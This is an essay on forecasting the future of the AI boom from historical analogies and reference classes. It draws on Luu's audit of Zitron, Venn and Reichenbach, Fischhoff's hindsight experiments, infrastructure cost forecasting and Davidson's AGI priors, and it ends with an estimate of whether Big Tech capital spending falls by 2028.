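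Programming is the largest proven market for AI. The Argument estimates that the US spends about $250 billion a year on programmers' salaries. If AI made American programmers 20% more productive, the extra work would be worth about $50 billion a year, and AI companies could charge for only part of that. The writer, who is generally optimistic about AI, thinks that programming alone probably can't pay for all the planned data centres. The investment makes sense only if AI improves or proves equally useful in other kinds of work.

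### Dan Luu's audit of Zitron's predictions

Zitron has made many predictions about AI, and in 2026 the programmer Dan Luu checked them in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He found that nearly all the predictions he could score had failed. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found those generally wrong too. Ray Kurzweil, a famous optimist about technology, had claimed 86% accuracy on one set of his predictions, but Luu counted only about 7% as correct.

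Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the original posts. He corrected ChatGPT where he thought it had misread them. He scored only predictions whose outcome was known, and left out any that nobody could prove false or that were bound to come true.

In a November 2024 talk, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. From 2023 to 2025, Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion to $201 billion, Alphabet's from $307 billion to $403 billion and Microsoft's from $228 billion to $305 billion. Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million users by the deadline.

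One of Luu's exclusions helped Zitron's critics by removing a correct prediction. Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised more money. Luu left this out because it was almost certain to be true of any company spending more than it earned.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows why such predictions matter. It is the average of:

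(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a 99.9% chance to something that fails to happen scores 0.998. If the forecaster also gets nine safe predictions right at 99.9%, the average falls to 0.1. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25 and look worse, even though the first forecaster was wrong on the only difficult question.

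Luu's audit has weaknesses, and he admits several. Zitron did not attach probabilities to his predictions, so Luu inferred very high confidence from his language, which may partly reflect his style. Luu scored the predictions by himself and expected to have made mistakes. After publication, he corrected an entry for a prediction that he had thought was about GPT-5 but was probably about GPT-4.5. ChatGPT chose the list of predictions, and it is made by one of the companies Zitron attacks. These weaknesses do not affect the examples about revenue and Gemini's users, which anyone can check.

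Zitron does not seem to have answered Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. Luu's list of failed predictions runs until November 2025. Most of the later predictions Luu found either had no date or were about a time that had not yet come. Zitron wrote that he had realised it "isn't super useful to attach things to time".

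Zitron's defenders told Luu that he had ignored Zitron's other arguments, that Zitron had never said some of the things attributed to him, or that Zitron was early rather than wrong. Being early is a poor defence of Zitron's claims about capability, because models improved after he said they could not. It is a more reasonable defence of his financial claims, because a company can lose money for years before it fails. Luu accepts that AI companies could still lose much of their value, but argues that this would mostly change who profits from AI, since the models would still exist.

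The Argument finds that Zitron has kept his conclusion but changed his reasons for it. In 2024 he wrote that companies were not using AI and that models were not getting much more efficient. By 2026 the price of GPT-4-level ability had fallen about a thousandfold, which made these claims hard to defend, and he relied more on accusing AI companies of lying about their revenue. He also argued that developers were building too many data centres and that many data centres were not getting built. Unbuilt data centres would reduce the losses he expected from overbuilding.

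### What shared promoters can tell us

Extravagant promises are weak evidence that a technology will fail, because promoters make them for successful technologies as well. Suppose they make such promises for 90% of the technologies that later disappoint and 80% of those that succeed. If a technology starts with a 30% chance of lasting disappointment, hearing the promises should raise that chance to:

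(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

Evidence of use can change the estimate much more. Suppose that 40% of successful technologies have hundreds of millions of regular users after four years, and only 5% of technologies that later disappoint do. A technology with that many users would have about a 6% chance of lasting disappointment. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as hype is common among both successes and failures and heavy use is rare among failures. The conclusion is only about whether people keep using the technology, not whether investors profit from it.

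The overlap in promoters is better evidence about how far to trust them than about AI itself. Citi, McKinsey and Gartner overestimated the metaverse by wide margins, so their long-range forecasts for AI deserve less weight than their surveys of what companies are doing now. If Diehl is right that investors came to AI because they had nowhere better to put their money, the amount they have invested is also weaker evidence that AI will pay off. Meta's $67 billion of losses show that a rich company can keep funding a product for years even when it has few customers.

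## What goes wrong when the analogy is chosen after the conclusion?

History contains enough technologies to support almost any forecast about AI. Someone who expects AI to disappoint can compare its promoters with those of the metaverse, while someone who expects it to succeed can compare its user growth with the early internet's. Both comparisons may be accurate, but neither provides much evidence if the person chose the conclusion first and then looked for a technology to match it.

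### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures could both be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go. He has a 90% chance of coming to harm if we class him as an Englishman, but a 90% chance of getting better if we class him as a consumptive.

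Figures for English consumptives would help, but Smith also has an age, a diet and an occupation, and each puts him in another class with its own rate. Venn pointed out that everything has an unlimited number of properties and so belongs to an unlimited number of classes. Nothing about Smith determines which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that comes from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

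Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works well enough for life insurance, where even a narrow class may contain thousands of people. It doesn't help Smith's doctor, who has reliable figures for two overlapping classes, neither of which contains the other. It also fails when there are too few cases. The narrowest class that contains today's AI has only one member, whose outcome the forecaster is trying to predict.

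Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that people cannot escape the reference class problem by changing their definition of probability. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about AI to base it on, and different facts lead to different numbers. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, we can state AI's chance of stalling only given that it is a technology of some particular kind. Stating the kind makes a disagreement easier to see, but an investor still has to act on one number.

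*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, though not solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies, for example, can check its predictions against results and drop the classes that predict badly. Nobody can do this for the future of AI, because it will happen only once.

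Kahneman's textbook team was lucky to have an obvious reference class, other curriculum teams. In the interview that Conversable Economist reproduces, he says the choice is much less clear for a new film, which could be compared with the director's earlier films or with similar films by other people.

### Reference class tennis

When two people disagree about AI, each can answer the other's reference class with a different one. People on internet forecasting forums call this "reference class tennis". The phrase appears in a comment on taw's post on the forum LessWrong, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009). The commenter suspected that people reach a view by intuition and then look for similar cases to explain it to others, and recommended studying the causes at work in the case itself.

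Yudkowsky later gave examples from his own debates. The economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI with the farming and industrial revolutions and expected many AIs to compete in a crowded economy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grouped it with technologies that improve exponentially and expected the benefits to continue. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared it with programs such as Google Maps, which give advice and leave the decision to the user. Yudkowsky wrote that such people cling to a favourite reference class even after someone points out how AI differs from its members. He objected most to people who use the class to end the discussion by dismissing every awkward detail as an "inside view".

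One reader replied that anyone who insists on reasoning from the details of AI is still putting it in a reference class, that of things people forecast better from details than from the record of similar cases. Kahneman's colleagues made the same choice about their textbook, and their forecast was wrong by years.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for the biases of their friends, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. People also called some of these methods "inside view". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

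Kokotajlo's main objection was that these other methods gained undeserved credibility from being called the outside view. The experiments that supported the outside view had tested reference classes, so they gave no support to a general distrust of strange ideas. He had nothing against most of the methods themselves, but wanted forecasters to name the one they were using. A forecaster who has to say "reference class" can expect people to ask which one and why it is the best.

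Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He predicted that people would relabel the same arguments as "reference class forecasting" and keep picking classes that gave the answers they wanted.

Another reader defended the old term because he thought most commentators used past records too little. Participants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where volunteers predict political events, also had many reference classes to choose from, and the best of them still forecast well. He also gave an example where a reference class would have helped. Some people had argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match a human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had announced insect-level intelligence decades earlier, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had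 dated it to the 1970s. These earlier judgements were a good reason to distrust the latest one.

David Manheim, who has competed successfully in these tournaments, recommends consulting many reference classes. In *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post, he shows that a person's theory of a case determines which class looks natural. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might start from the life expectancy of North Korean men, which Manheim gives as 68. A doctor might look at Kim's family, since his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist would look at the record of dictators, then of dictators with nuclear weapons. Kim is the only member left if the class is limited to those who also know that Libya's ruler was killed after giving up his nuclear programme.

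Readers pointed out that a simple average of many classes can also mislead, because some are weaker than others and some are nearly the same class twice. The estimates for how soon the AI trend will change show the problem. AI Impacts' collection gave an 8% chance within two years, while Lindy's law, applied in May 2026, gave 22% if the trend began in 2019 and 54% if it began in September 2024. The average of the three is 28%. But two of them come from the same method, and if we average those first, the result is 23%. (The methods also define the end of a trend differently, so even 23% has no exact meaning.)

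Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing, but that on hard questions a forecaster who also understands the causes should beat one who only searches for better classes. To forecast share prices, he used the range implied by options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. He says he did far better than forecasters who built models from past prices.

Consulting many reference classes does little to prevent biased selection unless the forecaster reports them all, because someone who consults ten can still publish only the three that support their conclusion.

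### Lists that can have only one result

In February 2026 the technology blogger Terence Eden published *This time is different*, a list of twenty heavily promoted technologies that includes 3D television, jetpacks, hoverboards, blockchain, the metaverse, NFTs and Beanie Babies, which are soft toys. He complains that the people who promoted these things now promote AI and, when reminded of their record, answer that this time is different. He expects AI to be one of many technologies in use.

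The list includes only technologies that disappointed Eden, so its failure rate would be 100% even if most promoted technologies succeeded. A reader commented that the list left out the internet, even though it had also gone through a bubble, and added electricity and cars.

The items are also less alike than the list suggests. Eden concedes that all of them survive in some form except Quibi, a short-video service. That slightly overstates how many survive, since Google closed its Stadia game-streaming service in January 2023. Quantum computers and small nuclear reactors are still in development, so it is too early to call them failures.

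Even if Eden's subject is the promoters, as he could reply, we would need to look at everything they promoted to judge their record. For many of them, that probably includes successes such as smartphones and streaming video.

Optimists make the same mistake when they compare AI only with electricity, railways and the internet. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for example, has called AI "the new electricity". People remember these three technologies because they changed the world, so a list of them includes no failures. They also give little support to a forecast that investors will profit. Railways and the internet became indispensable, but British railway shares lost more than half their value in the late 1840s, and the Nasdaq index fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002.

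Suppose promoters have backed 100 technologies. A list of 20 failures proves only that at least 20% failed, and a list of 20 successes proves only that at most 80% did. Someone who has read both lists knows that the failure rate is between 20% and 80%.

Branwen (2014), in *Technology Forecasting*, makes a more careful case for optimism. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that critics usually find one obstacle in one version of a technology and conclude that the whole idea will fail. A technology needs only one route to success, however, and fails only if every route does. If there are n independent routes, each with a chance q of working, the chance that at least one works is:

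1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If all five depend on the same thing, such as funding, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%.

Branwen accepts that a single obstacle is enough to stop progress when it blocks every route, as a law of thermodynamics can. Heat blocked every route to faster clock speeds in ordinary computers, but computing as a whole could still improve in other ways. A forecast can therefore depend on how broadly the forecaster defines the goal.

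The examples in *Technology Forecasting* have the same weakness as Eden's, but they favor the opposite conclusion. Powered flight, the light bulb, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing are all goals that people reached. Branwen also cites virtual reality, whose developers overcame motion sickness through many small improvements. That technical success did not bring Horizon Worlds many visitors. His argument is about whether a technology can be made to work, and it is less useful for predicting how many people will use it.

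### The arithmetic of flexible choice

Branwen's formula also applies to arguments. Suppose a writer can choose from five past technologies, and each is equally likely to support or oppose the conclusion the writer wants, independently of the others. The chance that at least one supports it is:

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32 ≈ 97%

A writer who wants the opposite conclusion also has a 97% chance of finding a supporting example. The chance that both writers find one is 30/32, or about 94%. Even if each technology has only a 20% chance of supporting the conclusion, a writer with five to choose from will find at least one that does 67% of the time.

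Real analogies are not independent, since the metaverse and NFT booms shared many investors and happened at about the same time. This lowers the figures, but real writers have far more than five technologies to choose from.

Even a good analogy is weaker evidence when the writer was free to choose it. Suppose each analogy points to the truth 60% of the time, and a reader gives the conclusion a 50% chance before hearing any of them. The probability the reader should give it afterwards depends on how the writer chose which analogy to present.

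| What the reader learns | Chance that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|
| One analogy, picked at random, supports it | 60% |
| At least one of five supports it | 52% |
| Exactly four of five support it | 77% |
| Exactly two of five support it | 40% |

A reader who sees one supporting analogy can't tell how the writer chose it. If the writer considered five analogies and showed only a favourable one, the reader has learned almost nothing, because the writer left out the other four, which would have been informative.

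Even with a single technology, a writer can choose assumptions that change the result. Changing the start date for AI progress moved the result of Lindy's law from 18% to 54%. Gartner's metaverse forecast was too high by a factor of about 13 or 10,000, depending on whether Roblox counts as part of the metaverse. With four technologies, three quantities (capability, investment and adoption) and two periods, a writer already has 24 comparisons to try.

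None of this requires dishonesty. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a researcher's many possible analyses as a "garden of forking paths". They warn that a researcher who tries only one analysis can still be misled, because different data would have made a different analysis seem natural. Readers also select analogies, so even if a hundred writers each pick one in good faith, the ones that match the mood of the market will probably get the most attention.

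### Why the past looks predictable

Someone who chooses an analogy today also knows how the historical episode ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects people's judgement. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of real but unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate.

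One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each of these four got a different outcome, so three of the outcomes were false.

English-speaking students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them students rated an outcome as more likely after reading that it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

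The outcome students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a scale of one to seven, those who read that the British had won rated the importance of British officers learning caution after early defeats at 5.8, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People match a past case to AI by its important features, and they decide which features were important after learning the outcome. Heat now looks like the decisive fact about processors in 1999, but Borkar, who calculated how hot they would get, did not predict that clock speeds would stop rising.

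In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who did not know the outcome. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who had not read the outcome had answered. Reading an outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points.

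Learning from an outcome can be legitimate. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can reasonably raise the estimate of their chance of winning the next, for example from 2/4 to 3/5. The students had only one war to learn from, and their confidence rose whichever ending they read.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the experiment, with mixed results. One, which repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants, found the effect. The other two failed, and one of them, from 2025, concluded that the original work replicates poorly. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and real settings over fifty years, so the general effect is better supported than Fischhoff's exact figures. Warning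 people about the bias does little to reduce it.

Memory also biases the choice of analogy, because unusual events are easier to recall. *The least likely of times* (2005) describes three studies in which people recalled a past event and predicted how they would feel about a similar one in the future. One group could recall any event, and another had to recall an unusual one. The events they recalled were equally unusual, but only the group with a free choice made extreme forecasts. The other group apparently allowed for how unusual their example was. These studies were about feelings, so they are only suggestive for forecasts about technology. Still, a person who tries to think of a technology boom is more likely to remember the dot-com crash than the steady spread of relational databases.

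### How stray resemblances affect decisions

A resemblance can influence a decision even when it is plainly irrelevant. Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour. The students read essentially the same scenario, but with different incidental details.

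One version included details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars and an officials' briefing in a hall named after Winston Churchill. The other recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a hall named after Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state during much of that war. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention, even though details such as the hall's name have no bearing on whether an intervention will succeed. They seem to have drawn on the lesson of Munich, where in 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war.

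Gilovich found the same effect among people with more experience. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. All three samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

People may compare AI with the metaverse partly because both booms featured Mark Zuckerberg on stage and trillion-dollar forecasts from the same consultancies. These similarities have no bearing on whether a language model can write working code.

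In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews and declassified documents to examine whether American officials used analogies to make their 1965 decisions on Vietnam, or only to justify decisions they had already made. He reasoned that if analogies served only as justification, officials should have used them mainly in public, and the analogies should not explain the details of what they chose. He found that officials also relied on them in private.

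The Munich analogy could justify fighting in Vietnam, but on almost any scale. The Korean War gave more specific guidance. American troops had saved South Korea in 1950, but their advance toward the Chinese border brought China into the war. Officials with Korea in mind would want to intervene, but gradually enough to keep China out. President Johnson did this when he rejected his generals' harsher options.

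George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that the comparison with Korea was wrong. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a fairly stable government to defend and an open invasion to repel, while in Vietnam it had a weak ally and faced a rebellion. He preferred the comparison with France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam in 1954. His colleagues had answers to the French comparison and kept using the Korean one.

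Khong's evidence suggests that people don't always choose analogies after the conclusion. In this case, the analogy seems to have shaped the conclusion, and officials seem to have kept it despite a good list of objections. His evidence is not decisive, since officials also write private memos to persuade one another. The war is also famous because it went badly, so this case can't show how often analogies mislead governments.

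### What a late analogy is still good for

An analogy can be useful even if somebody chose it for bad reasons. Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, also distinguished how people arrive at an idea from the evidence that justifies it. A sceptic may bring up clock speeds only because they stopped rising, but the comparison still raises the sensible question of whether AI faces a limit like the one heat placed on clock speeds. The answer has to come from evidence about AI.

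People should test an analogy against results they did not know when they chose it. In late 2024, the comparison between extra processor cores and inference scaling suggested that AI would improve faster on work that a computer can check. METR's later tests support the comparison, because models still did worse on tasks that required judgement. Equal improvement on both kinds of work would have counted against it.

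TradeLens failed because it needed many companies to join at once. If the same problem slows AI, systems that several hospitals must share should spread more slowly than chatbots that one doctor can use alone. If the shared systems spread just as fast, the explanation is wrong for AI, even if it fits blockchain.

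## Do analogies improve forecasts when they are chosen by rule?

Analogies seem to improve forecasts when people list several and use a fixed rule to turn them into a prediction, although the experiments are small. The evidence for reference classes is stronger, but it comes from roads, railways and buildings, where forecasters can look up hundreds of finished projects. There are no finished cases for AI. Forecasters can still apply the same approach to a narrow question about AI, but they should expect a wide range as the answer.

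### Structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people who forecast by analogy stop looking once they find one case that supports their view. In their method, an expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates each one's similarity to the new case from 0 to 10, and notes which outcome each implies for the new case. An administrator then uses the outcome implied by the most similar case as the forecast.

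Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They recruited specialists in conflict and forecasting by email and disguised the conflicts so that these experts would not recognise them. Each expert read a description of no more than two pages and chose among three to six possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong discarded the answers of anyone who identified a case.

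For example, one expert compared the takeover with a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had the highest rating, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price first offered.

| Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts without the method | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
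| Structured analogies, expert knew only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, and first-hand knowledge of the closest | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from two of the eight conflicts, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport. In the other six, the average gain was less than 5 percentage points. The 60% figure is based on only 23 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. People who can recall two similar conflicts, one from their own lives, may know more about that kind of conflict and might have forecast well anyway.

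Experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the others. In the 22 cases where an expert's own forecast contradicted the analogies he or she had just listed, the forecast was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

But using more of the analogies did not improve the rule. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies in four ways, accuracy fell to about 40%. Knowing several cases may therefore help mainly by making the expert more likely to find a close one.

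A later test used a single disguised space mission. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked business students what share of its objectives the mission would achieve, choosing from five bands of 20 percentage points. Without help, 22.6% chose the right band, against 20% by chance. With a simpler version of structured analogies, 27.3% did. The students then discussed their analogies in small groups, and 57.1% of the groups chose the right band.

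That last figure probably means four groups out of seven. The students had already answered the question individually, so the groups had more time to think about it as well as more analogies. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. Litsiou and colleagues cite a review in which structured analogies reduced errors by an average of 40% over ten comparisons, but Armstrong and Green wrote that review of their own method.

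These experiments suggest that listing several cases and committing to a rule probably works better than unaided judgement when a dispute will end soon in one of a few known ways. They did not test forecasts of how a technology will develop over many years, and forecasters today cannot have first-hand knowledge of cases as old as the railway boom of the 1840s.

### The record on large projects

Reference class forecasting has a longer record. Flyvbjerg reports that Britain made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003 and that the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005. A planner in Britain starts from the ordinary cost estimate and adds a percentage based on how far similar past projects went over budget.

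Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 British transport projects that used the method. Their costs exceeded the budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% in a government study of 50 earlier projects. Planners had set budgets that they expected 50% of the British projects to stay within, and 62% did. Park also examined 68 American projects that did not use the method. Planners expected 70% of those to stay within budget, but only 53% did.

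The comparison has several weaknesses. The earlier British study covered many kinds of public project, not just transport, and Park could not check its records because the government had not kept them. Park counted only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst. The budgets she used date from the decision to build, after much of the rise in a project's cost has already happened.

A lower overrun also does not mean that projects became cheaper or that planners understood them better. If every old budget had been 31% larger, the average overrun would have fallen from 38% to:

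1.38 / 1.31 − 1 ≈ 5%

This is still useful to a treasury, which needs to know how much money to set aside. But individual projects remained hard to predict. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results for the method. Average cost overruns are 40% for rail, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games, so the choice of class matters a great deal. One study they describe found that reference class forecasting outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Another found that narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts but less reliable statistics, because fewer projects qualified.

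They also report a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some that lost money, but it would also have rejected some worth building, and the whole portfolio would have done no better. Similarly, an investor who relied on a pessimistic base rate and avoided every heavily promoted technology would have missed the successful ones.

Researchers still disagree about why the method works. Flyvbjerg thought it would help less where planners deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. Kahneman told Park that it should correct for deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism, because it starts from past results rather than the planner's estimate. Other researchers attribute inaccurate estimates more to complexity and ordinary error than to bias. If Kahneman is right, someone forecasting AI progress could discount a promoter's claims without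 deciding whether the promoter believes them.

### Why AI is a harder case

The precision of an average depends heavily on the number of finished cases. With Park's 39 British projects, the margin of error on the average overrun is about 13 percentage points either way. With only four projects and the same variation in results, the margin would be about 63 points, making the average almost useless to a planner.

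Planners can also correct their percentages as roads are finished each year, but AI forecasters can't do the same because the future of AI will happen only once. The reference class problem is also milder for planners, because everyone agrees that a road should be compared with other roads.

### Davidson's forecast of 2021

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) is probably the most careful attempt to forecast AI from reference classes chosen before looking at AI's recent progress. Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He defined AGI roughly as software that can do almost any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. The report came out in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest.

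As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats every calendar year as one attempt to build AGI. Each attempt has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Every failed year is a little evidence that it is low. If f is the chance that a forecaster would have given the first year, and n is the number of failed years since, then:

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

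With f set to 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives absurd results here. Someone who used it in 1956, when AI research began, would have given AGI a 98% chance of arriving within 50 years. Davidson therefore used reference classes to choose a more sensible value of f.

His classes included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. The conjectures had the clearest statistics, with roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He had to rely much more on judgement for the others. He settled on 1/300 for f, and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

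The chance of success within the next k years is:

k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

After 65 failed years, this gives 15 / (300 + 65 + 14), or about 4%, for the 15 years to 2036. The result is 1.4% if f is 1/1,000 and 8.4% if f is 1/100. Davidson also counted attempts by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by calendar years, which gave higher figures. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

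One commenter on the forum version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and so cannot have a sensible probability. Davidson's first-trial probability, f, can be restated without that term. Setting f at 1/300 amounts to saying that someone in 1956 should have put the chance of AGI within 50 years at about 14%. That claim is meaningful, though people can reasonably disagree with it. The choice of f could change the estimated yearly chance of AGI about tenfold, while 65 years of failure lowered it only from 1/300 to 1/365.

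A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that its estimate of the probability of AGI was too low. The commenter reasoned that if the number of people interested in AI's arrival grows exponentially until it happens, most of them will live shortly before it arrives, so someone asking now should expect AGI soon. But the same argument would apply to any fast-growing group waiting for something, even if it never happens.

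The most serious objection is that the model leaves out partial progress. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next year is 1/370, compared with 1/365 after 65 years. What language models learned to do in those five years doesn't change the estimate, because the formula records only whether AGI has arrived. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point that other evidence should change, and by late 2026 that evidence matters far more than the starting point.

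### A short procedure

The experiments, the record on projects and Davidson's report suggest a few habits for anyone who wants to forecast AI from history.

1. Name the quantity and the date. "AI will disappoint" cannot be scored, but a spending total for a given year can.
2. State the cause that the past cases and the new one are supposed to share.
3. Write the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out.
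4. Include every case that fits the rule, whether it succeeded or failed.
5. Consult more than one class, and report all the results.
6. Say in advance what result would show that the comparison is wrong.

Nobody has tested this exact list. The third and fourth steps have the most support because they distinguish Park's projects from a collection of famous disasters.

### Will the largest technology companies spend less in 2028?

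Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI computing, so a fall in their spending would be an important sign that the boom was ending. The question is whether their combined reported capital spending, not adjusted for inflation, will be lower in calendar year 2028 than in 2026. This measure is imperfect because it includes Amazon's warehouses and can miss data centres that the companies lease.

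In earlier infrastructure booms, companies built ahead of demand because each feared that a rival would win the customers first. New capacity took years to finish, so construction continued until a lot of it opened at once and returns fell. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies planned for internet traffic to double every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. The four technology companies are also competing to build early, and their data centres take a year or more to complete.

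The rule limits the class to networks in Britain or the United States that were built mainly with private money and whose construction rose for at least three years in a row and at least doubled. Each year of the rise counts once, and the outcome is whether construction was lower two years after that year. Starting from the peak of each boom would be a mistake, because construction after a peak is lower by definition. The rule was not chosen blind, since the British railway and American telecoms booms are famous for how they ended.

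Four well-documented booms fit. The figures below are approximate. Those for American railways are miles of new line, which lag behind spending.

| Boom | Years of rising construction | Peak | Two years after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–47 | Over £40 million | Down by about a third |
| US railways after the Civil War | 1866–71 | 7,400 miles | Down by over 40% |
| US railways, next boom | 1878–82 | 11,600 miles | Down by two thirds |
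| US telecoms | 1996–2000 | Over $100 billion | Down by about 40% |

These booms contain 20 rising years. Construction was clearly lower two years after five of them (the four peak years and 1881). For three others, the two figures are so close that the result depends on which data one uses. Based on this class, the chance that construction will be lower two years after a rising year is therefore between 25% (5/20) and 40% (8/20).

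A different rule would have changed this result a lot. The four companies' spending dipped slightly in 2023 and has risen since, so 2026 is the third year of the present rise. If we count only the third year of each boom, construction fell in at most one of four cases. If we count the third year and all later ones, it fell in between five and eight of 12 cases, or 42% to 67%. Because the results vary this much, the rule has to be chosen before counting the cases. Counting every rising year is the most cautious choice, because nobody knows how far through the boom 2026 is.

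The list of four booms is also incomplete. Histories of booms give less coverage to networks that grew quickly and then levelled off, as American electricity companies did in the 1920s. Including more of these networks would probably lower the estimate.

A second reference class, the companies' own history, suggests a lower chance. Their combined spending rose over each of the six two-year periods from 2012 to 2024. Laplace's rule, which is more reasonable here than for AGI, gives a chance of 1/(6 + 2), or about 12%, that spending will fall over the next two-year period. But six periods from a single long expansion are weak evidence about how that expansion will end.

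Of the three analogies, the AI winters are the most relevant because they were collapses in funding. Two winters began in the 51 years when one could have, which would imply about an 8% chance that another begins within two years. However, spending could fall without a winter, and these four companies pay for most of their investment from profitable businesses.

The metaverse boom is relevant mainly because of Meta, and the evidence is mixed. Meta spent on virtual worlds for years, which suggests that a lack of customers may not quickly stop a rich company from investing. But after its share price collapsed in 2022, Meta cut its total capital spending the next year. Blockchain provides little evidence because no comparable companies built it at this scale.

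The processor power wall is the least useful of the three analogies. A technical limit could reduce spending if customers stopped paying for better models, or increase it if chips improved more slowly and companies had to buy more of them. We can't tell from the analogy which effect would be larger.

Averaging the two classes gives an estimate of about 19% to 26%. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 is a reason to raise that estimate somewhat. British railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after railway shares did, partly because shareholders had already promised to pay further instalments. American telecoms shares peaked in early 2000, and spending was falling by 2001. On the other hand, companies have already committed money to data centres that they will still be paying for in 2027.

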